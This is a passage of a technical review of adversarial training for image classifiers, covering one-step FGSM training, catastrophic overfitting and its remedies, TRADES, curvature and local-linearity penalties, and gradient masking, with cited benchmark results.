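With ε = 8 and α = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value that starts at −6 and has a positive gradient ends at 4, which R+FGSM could not produce. On digits, the uniform start alone raised average robust accuracy from 34.58% to 72.92%. Adding a full step of size ε raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

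On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Wong and colleagues measured the following results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
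| Seven-step PGD, similar schedule | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The paper is best known for training a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, against 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same hardware. The single attack step accounts for little of this difference. With the same engineering improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack contributed a factor of about 2.8. The remaining factor of roughly 280 came from lower-precision arithmetic, a different network, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs (passes through the training images) from 205 to 10.

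The researchers concluded that one-step training is as effective as PGD training. This is true relative to earlier published PGD results, but in their own comparison, PGD with similar engineering was 4.6 points better. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, their method kept 30.18% accuracy after 12 hours of training, compared with 31.08% after 52 hours of free training.

The robustness from one-step training was real. Wong and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with one-step and PGD training, then used formal verification to compute their exact robustness at ε = 0.1. The one-step network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD network on 96.7%. Their CIFAR-10 network was too large to verify this way, but RobustBench lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 43.21%, close to the 44.04% of Mądry's network.

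### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two, a fairly robust network loses its resistance to almost all stronger attacks, while still resisting the attack it trains on. Starting the attack from the unaltered image or taking too large a step can cause this. The learning-rate schedule and the length of training also affect the risk.

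Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with plain FGSM and saving the weights every 100 batches. About 20 epochs in, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Between two consecutive saves, it dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM was no longer producing damaging changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images, which would explain why its clean accuracy improved.

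The cosine gave a short warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, but measurements taken once per epoch miss this. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly lost that robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These were mostly images on which the correct class had only a narrow lead.

Wong and colleagues proposed a safeguard that takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. For plain FGSM, this produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy, because training had ended early. The check can also miss the collapse if its attack is too weak. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse because of gradient masking, which a ten-step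 attack exposed.

### Why random starts only postpone the collapse

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by adding variety to the changes made to training images. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the network can learn to resist only those extreme changes and not the smaller ones between them. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on their collapsed networks tended to find smaller changes than PGD attacks on networks that had not collapsed.

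Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the idea by removing the variety in the size of PGD's changes. They ran ten-step PGD, then pushed the change to every pixel out to −ε or ε before updating the weights. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for standard PGD training. Training only on extreme changes is therefore harmless if the search finds good ones.

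Their alternative explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. Some of the gradient step cancels the random start, and clipping removes some of the rest. They derived the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which is a better approximation over shorter distances. On the curve d − d²/8 from the PGD example, a step of 7 gains 0.875, while a step of 8 gains nothing.

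Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as the random start, as would be expected if size is what matters. With early stopping in every case, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

The random start makes the perturbation slightly smaller, which prevents collapse only up to a slightly larger ε. In experiments without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger values of ε.

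### Keeping the gradient aligned

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the failure of the straight-line approximation by measuring gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. If the loss is linear in that region, the alignment is 1. In one FGSM training run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which training collapsed. At the same time, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

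The collapse does not require a deep network. They reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so they added a general penalty to the training loss instead:

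λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the limit and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at any tested ε, including 32/255.

However, training with the penalty takes about three times as long as FGSM training, because reducing the penalty requires computing how the gradients themselves depend on the weights. Each update takes the equivalent of roughly six passes, not far below the eight that seven-step PGD needs.

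### More noise and no clipping

Smaller perturbations cannot be the whole explanation for avoiding the collapse, because a method called N-FGSM avoids it with larger ones. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, draw the starting noise from −2ε to 2ε, twice the range that Wong and colleagues used, then take a full FGSM step of size ε without clipping the result. At ε = 8/255, a pixel value can change by up to 24 levels out of 255, and the root-mean-square change is about 12 levels, compared with 7 for the clipped random start. N-FGSM training still stayed stable at every ε they tested on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, up to 16/255.

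The noise is essential, because enlarging the gradient step without it still led to collapse. A larger step also needs more noise. With noise up to ε, a gradient step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

They interpret the noise as data augmentation, a harmless variation of the training image, and think the attack should start from the noisy image with its full budget. Clipping around the original image prevents this. When the noise has already moved a pixel close to the limit, clipping cuts off much of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation closer to plain noise. Plots of the loss surface at the end of training also looked smooth for N-FGSM and distorted for the clipped random start.

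So shrinking the perturbation is only one way to prevent the collapse. Both results fit the view that one-step training works as long as the loss stays nearly linear around each image. Developers can therefore monitor that linearity, but this view doesn't explain why it breaks down so suddenly.

N-FGSM matched or beat the gradient-alignment penalty with about a third of the compute. It still performed worse than ten-step PGD, and the gap grew with ε. It also needed different settings in a few cases with larger networks or other data.

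The ImageNet results give reason to doubt fixed rules about when collapse occurs. At ε = 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% robust accuracy, while FGSM with the clipped random start kept 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had observed the reverse at the same ε, where FGSM with the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat the runs with different seeds, so chance or details of the training schedule may explain the disagreement.

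### Adapting the step to the loss surface

Training can measure how curved the loss currently is instead of fixing the noise and the step in advance. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a smaller change can do more damage to a collapsed network. One such network's accuracy stayed high against an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist particular sizes of change instead of all sizes within the limit.

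SORA uses two gradients. The first, g, comes from the attack. The second, g′, is the gradient at the attacked image, which the weight update supplies at almost no extra cost, as in free training. The method compares them with

v = (sign(g) · g′) / ‖g‖₁

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of g's entries. If the loss is linear, the gradients are equal and v is 1. If the loss bends, v falls. A running average of v then sets the largest allowed step for the next batch:

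α* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) )

Brightness is measured from 0 to 1. At ε = 8/255, the cap stays at its maximum of 16/255 until v drops below about 0.68. At v = 0.5 the cap is 10/255, and at v = 0 it is 5/255. The attack then starts from a random point and moves every pixel value by a random amount between zero and the cap.

On CIFAR-10 the cap stayed at its maximum for nearly all of training. It mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where it kept changing and SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's lead was smaller, at 18.56% to 15.52%. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, which favours a method that adjusts itself. But Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the rival methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without losing accuracy elsewhere.

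Their own tests suggest that the random step sizes contribute very little. On PathMNIST, removing them lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive cap lowered it to 17.23%. This weakens the claim that varying the step size prevents the collapse, at least once the cap responds to curvature.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, do without noise altogether. They noticed that collapse is common under an ℓ∞ limit and absent under an ℓ2 limit, and built an attack, ℓp-FGSM, that can lie anywhere between the two:

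δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p grows towards infinity, this becomes FGSM, which moves every pixel value equally far. At p = 2, each value moves in proportion to its gradient. If one value's gradient is 100 times as large as another's, the value with the smaller gradient moves 1% as far as the other at p = 2 and 86% as far at p = 32.

The researchers argue that collapse occurs when a few pixel values dominate the gradient. Most of the FGSM perturbation then goes to values that hardly affect the loss, and the perturbation points in a very different direction from the gradient. They measure this concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which equals the number of pixel values when all the gradients are equally large and 1 when only one of them is non-zero. This measure dropped sharply as collapse began. Their method therefore sets p separately for each image, lowering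 it when the image's gradient is concentrated.

On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, ℓp-FGSM kept 19.79% accuracy, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM. The two were nearly equal at 2/255. On CIFAR-10, ℓp-FGSM scored 49.62% under AutoAttack, but that version used a noisy start and an extra consistency term, so the result isn't evidence for training without noise.

It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from the change of direction, because lowering p shrinks the perturbation too. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradients are all equally large, p = 32 reduces each change from ε to about 0.78ε, which is smaller than the reduced FGSM step that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found sufficient at 8/255. Comparing perturbations of equal size would help to separate the two effects.

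### Drifting weights and a reset

These explanations all concern the attack or the loss around each image. Pan asks what happens to the weights, and why further training does not restore robustness once it is lost.

The experiment uses a running average of the weights, which many training programs keep anyway. After every batch, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

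Pan took pairs of w̄ and w from around the collapse and tested networks at points on the straight line between them, rerunning the training attack at each point. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction in which the training loss hardly changes. Gradient descent therefore does little to reverse the drift.

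Pan's training protocol may partly explain the flatness. It uses strong label smoothing, which assigns about 40% of the target probability to incorrect classes, so even perfect predictions leave a loss of about 1.5. A 7.5% change in the total loss can therefore be a much larger share of the part that training can reduce.

The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current one collapsed. Much of this difference is a delay, because 100 batches after the collapse, the weights from those batches make up only about 5% of the average. Pan adds that averaging also cancels much of the drift if it is random, with no preferred direction. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from a public benchmark, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within 100 epochs in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it eventually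 collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the data.

To repair a collapse, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five. The 8-point threshold separates healthy runs, where accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, from collapses, where the first bad epoch always brought a dip of at least 9.6. The reset has to come early. In one run, a threshold of 10 delayed it by an epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

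Resetting did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%. In that setting the drift does have a preferred direction and eventually moves the average with it. This fits the theory poorly, because Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training. The successful version adds a random start and two penalties on differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. It averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack over four CIFAR-10 runs.

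Pan compared this with results that a benchmark had published for other methods, all at ε = 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| Clipped random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% |
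| Pan's penalties and reset | 50.45% | 27.15% |

PGD with averaged weights is a fairer baseline for the fast methods than plain PGD, because averaging alone adds about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10. Pan's method matches this baseline in roughly half the training time, 1.05 hours compared with about two. The clipped random start is unreliable, with a standard deviation of more than five points on CIFAR-10.

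The reset's own contribution is less clear. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but it triggered in only one of those four, so the other three stayed robust without its help. It never triggered on CIFAR-100. Pan notes that no collapse in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The best evidence for the mechanism is a control experiment on the run that needed the reset, in which resetting at a fixed epoch, without detection, brought the run to 49.99%.

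### Choosing the attack at random

Training can also vary the attack, as in Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the program randomly selects either the network being trained or one of several already trained networks, and computes the one-step attack on it. The network being trained can learn to distort its own gradient but not the gradients of the other networks, so it cannot weaken attacks computed on them.

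This helped against attackers who prepare their attack on a substitute model. The researchers tested it with attacks made on networks that had played no part in training. Against the worst of these, the error of their larger ImageNet network fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step adversarial training to 27.0%, while its error on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. Multi-step attacks that used the network's own weights still succeeded about as often as before. Taking training attacks from networks other than the one being trained mattered more than taking them from many different networks. For a smaller network, adding a third source to the two already trained ones lowered the worst transferred error only from 34.0% to 33.4%.

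More recent work uses random selection to try to make classifiers resist many kinds of input change at once. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned robust classifiers on 21 attacks, including ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, blur, fog and compression artefacts. Computing all 21 for every batch is slow, so their method picks one each time. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must divide a limited number of pulls between machines that seem to pay well and those they have barely tried.

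Each attack earns a reward for how quickly the loss under that attack has recently fallen and for how training on it has affected the loss under the others. The method turns the reward R into a score:

exp(10 · R) + √( 2 · log(N) / n )

N is the total number of selections and n is the number of times the method has selected this attack, so the second term favours attacks it has rarely chosen. The method selects each attack with probability proportional to its score times a weight for how much the developer cares about that attack.

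The gain over simpler random selection was small. On CIFAR-10, weighted average robust accuracy was 51.79%, compared with 51.41% with fixed probabilities, a difference of about one standard deviation. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 57.76% compared with 55.91%. A fixed rotation through the attacks scored only 53.03% on SVHN, so random order seemed to help there. The clearest benefit was speed. Fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, while the best method that computes every attack took more than 13 hours to reach similar accuracy.

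### Randomness after training

Some defences randomise the deployed system instead. Tramèr and colleagues describe two from a 2017 competition, both built on their ensemble-trained network. One randomly resized and padded each incoming image and came second, with an average accuracy of 92.4%. The other added random perturbations to the images and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack in the competition. The winning entry averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

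This kind of randomness complicates testing because an attack has to average its gradients over many runs, as with the oscillator network. Random starts, noise, random step sizes and random choice of attack apply only during training. The finished network always gives the same answer for the same image, so standard AutoAttack can test it.

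## Smoothing the loss around each input: TRADES and local linearity

Some methods change what training minimises by adding a penalty when the network's outputs or loss change sharply near an image. The best known is TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). YOPO comes from a different group.

### Splitting the robust error

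Robust error is the share of inputs that an attacker can make the network misclassify. Zhang and colleagues split it into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where its answer changes. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 12.86% and a measured boundary error of 43.10%. TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

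min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities change under attack. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over the classes, where p is a class's probability on the clean image and q is its probability on the altered one. The developer chooses β, the weight of the KL term.

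Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. The network's output is (0.9, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) after the most damaging allowed change. Then:

CE = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.2263

With β = 6, the loss is 0.105 + 1.358 = 1.463. The divergence term makes up more than nine tenths of this, even though the attack has not changed the network's answer. A network that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every image has zero divergence, so its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the value of β. At β = 1 the first network has the lower loss, at 0.332, but above about β = 2.6 the constant network has the lower loss. A high β therefore favours outputs that change little under attack, even if they carry little information about the image.

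The divergence term does not use the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. But on an image the network gets wrong, the term penalises changes towards the right answer as much as changes away from it.

TRADES searches for the largest divergence with PGD, but it cannot start from the clean image. The divergence is zero there, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too and gives the attack no direction. The search therefore starts from a tiny random shift. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, describe the shape of the divergence near the image:

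KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F(x) δ

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how steeply the log-probabilities of the classes change with each pixel value. Doubling a small δ quadruples the divergence, and TRADES can reduce the divergence only by making the outputs change less around the image.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form bounds the robust error when there are two classes. They describe the multi-class version and its approximate search as heuristics.

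### What raising β does

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by over 5 more. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the task.

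On a wide network, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With β = 1 it reached 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% from PGD training. PGD training therefore loses some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return.

Running the same attack on the β = 6 network for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered its accuracy only to 56.43%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%, more than three points further.

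### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

Zhang and colleagues motivated TRADES with an example where accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε that are alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but an attack can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

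Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed a case that looks more like image recognition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises their result that, on some data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but any robust classifier has to ignore those clues.

Suppose one clue is right 95% of the time and is too strong for an attacker to reverse. Another 1,000 clues are weak, each averaging 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each one by 0.2 makes it wrong about 99.9% of the time. Using only the strong clue is robust, but it lowers clean accuracy by nearly 5 points.

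Both constructions need classes that touch or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 of the brightness range in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual ε of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. In SVHN, the smallest distance was 0.094, three times ε, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

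They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If classes are at least 0.212 apart, no change smaller than half that distance, 0.106, can alter its answer.

The proof assumes that the locations of all possible images of each class are known, but a training set contains only a sample of them. A new picture of a horse may be far from every training image, and the nearest one may show a dog. The proof therefore shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, because robust networks do much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved both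 clean and robust accuracy on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

The pixel distance between images is also an imperfect guide to what people see, since people misclassify many of the attacked images that fool Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Changes of 8/255 (about 0.031) are well below 0.106, so the classifier in the proof would still give those images their original labels.

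Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) prove another limit on the conflict between robustness and accuracy in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. For two classes and classifiers of any shape, they compare the most robust classifier with the one that makes the fewest errors on clean data. The distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most a constant times ε if the border between the classes is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Dividing ε by four therefore divides the bound by four in the smooth case and by two in the case with corners.

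This does not contradict the strips, because the theorem fixes the data and then makes ε smaller, whereas the strips narrow along with ε. The theorem also measures how far the border moves, not how many more images the classifier gets wrong. Its finite-data version needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.031, that is more than 10^6,900, so the guarantee has no direct use for photographs.

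Some conflicts remain even with infinitely many examples. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even then, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy in most of the cases the paper studies. Its data come from overlapping bell-shaped clusters, as in the example with the weak clues.

The strips explain well how accuracy and robustness can conflict, but they are a poor model of photographs such as those in CIFAR-10, where measurements suggest that better training can reduce the conflict. RobustBench lists two systems that combine a robust network with a second network and have clean accuracies of 95.19% and 95.23%, above the 94.78% of its ordinarily trained model. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%. The robust networks in both systems were trained on 50 million synthetic images,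 and the comparison favors these systems because the ordinarily trained model is a single, smaller network. With ordinary amounts of data, robust training still lowers clean accuracy, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

### Penalising curvature: CURE

TRADES smooths the network's outputs, while two other methods act on the shape of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) observed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training makes the loss around each image much less curved. To test whether this lower curvature was the source of the robustness or a side effect, they reduced curvature without training on adversarial examples.

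A one-dimensional case shows why curvature matters. Suppose the loss has slope g at the image and curves upwards with curvature ν. The smallest change that raises the loss by c is

(g/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1 )

With g = 1 and c = 1, the required change is 1 when the loss is a straight line and 0.5 when it is curved with ν = 4, even though both losses have the same slope at the image.

Encouraging local linearity is consistent with Goodfellow's explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. That explanation concerns a large slope added up over thousands of pixels. A linear function can have a large or small slope, so reducing curvature does not by itself reduce the slope.

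The method, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss ℓ:

ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a step of length 1 in the direction that FGSM would take, h sets how far to move along z, and γ is the weight of the penalty. If the loss is a straight line in that direction, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. CURE penalises differences in both the direction and the length of the two gradients, while gradient alignment, the later penalty for one-step training, compares only directions.

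Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks with CURE for 20 epochs. Its penalty takes two gradient calculations, while training against a strong attack takes around ten. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the wide network reached 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. The smaller ResNet-18 reached 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore accounts for much of the robustness that adversarial training provides, but not all of it.

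### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE checks the gradient at one other point. Local linearity regularisation looks for the worst departure from a straight line anywhere within the limit. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

This γ is a measurement, unlike the γ in CURE, which is a weight. The last term, δᵀ∇ℓ(x), is the change in loss that the gradient at the image predicts. On the curve d − d²/8 from the PGD example, the gradient predicts a rise of 8 at d = 8, but the real change is 0, so the gap is 8, the largest in the allowed range.

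The real change in loss can never exceed the predicted change plus this gap:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right are small for every allowed δ, no attack within the limit can raise the loss much. Qin and colleagues therefore minimise

ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

where δ* is the change with the largest gap, and λ and μ are weights. The first penalty straightens the loss and the second makes it less steep. In practice a short gradient search finds δ*, and it can miss the worst point, so a low training loss does not amount to a proof of robustness.

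The method's main advantage is that it needs only a short search. When the group trained adversarially with one or two PGD steps, the measured gap grew to about 10 and the networks had 0.0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, the gap was about 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. With the linearity penalty, a network trained using only two steps reached 44.50% accuracy. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later used a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting in one-step training.

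### How the methods compare

Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with each method and attacked it at ε = 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 gradient steps, and the strong one tries every wrong class in turn:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
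| Local linearity | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

PGD training ranks first under the weak attack but third under the strong one. The smoother methods lose less accuracy under the strong attack, as expected if a simple search already comes close to the worst case when the loss is nearly linear.

TRADES and local linearity have almost the same AutoAttack score on RobustBench, 53.08% and 52.84%, while CURE scores 38.50%. The 0.24-point difference is too small to rank the first two, because their networks and ε differ. The TRADES network has 34 layers, the local linearity network has 40 somewhat narrower ones, and the TRADES group used a slightly smaller ε of 0.031. The leaderboard lists the CURE network as a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the wide network in the CURE paper, not the ResNet-18, which had 81.2%. CURE trails TRADES and local linearity by more than 14 points, which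 is too much for the slightly different ε to explain, and it also came last in the controlled comparison.

On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, local linearity training with two steps kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The test covered only 1,000 images, and the researchers left out their strongest attack because trying all 1,000 classes takes too long. At ε = 16/255, both methods kept about 6% accuracy, and local linearity training had only 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

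Adversarial training also makes the loss more linear around each input without an explicit penalty. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured departures from linearity on 10,000 ImageNet images and found them about a hundred times smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training. A penalty on gradient size reduced them nearly as much, but the adversarially trained network was more linear and more robust.

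### When smoothing hides the attack

A smoothness penalty can mislead developers if the loss is smooth only at the points where training measures it. Suppose the loss is flat at an image but climbs steeply once a pixel has changed by three levels. A penalty on the gradient at the image is then zero. An attack that follows this gradient fails because the gradient is zero, but the adversarial example still exists. This is called gradient masking, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that because of it, small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

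Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalised the gradient. Its clean accuracy was 95.34%, but 20-step PGD reduced it to 0%. RobustBench lists other defences based on regularisation that failed almost completely. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks* has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy, and *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* has 90.84% and 1.35%. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether gradient masking was the cause.

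CURE and local linearity are harder to satisfy in this misleading way because they compare the image with points some distance from it. To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their wide network with a gradient-free method. If masking had caused PGD to miss adversarial examples, this attack should have succeeded more often than PGD. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under this attack and 41.1% under 100-step PGD, so they found no sign of masking.

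TRADES can fail this check. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed:

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Gradient-free attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

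A developer who chose between these two networks by their PGD scores would pick the one with half the robustness.

The group trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under the gradient-free attack. At β = 3 with a batch size of 256, seven of ten runs were unstable. At β = 1, all ten were unstable at every batch size. At β = 6, one of ten was unstable with a batch size of 128, and none were with larger batches. At β = 3 with a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. Instability was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so these counts are weak evidence about the original TRADES network, which used β = 6 on CIFAR-10 and has remained robust under AutoAttack.

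Li and colleagues attribute the problem to comparing two outputs without using the label. Training can reduce the measured divergence by making large differences hard for the search to find. When the problem occurred, networks sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as in the label leaking Kurakin described.

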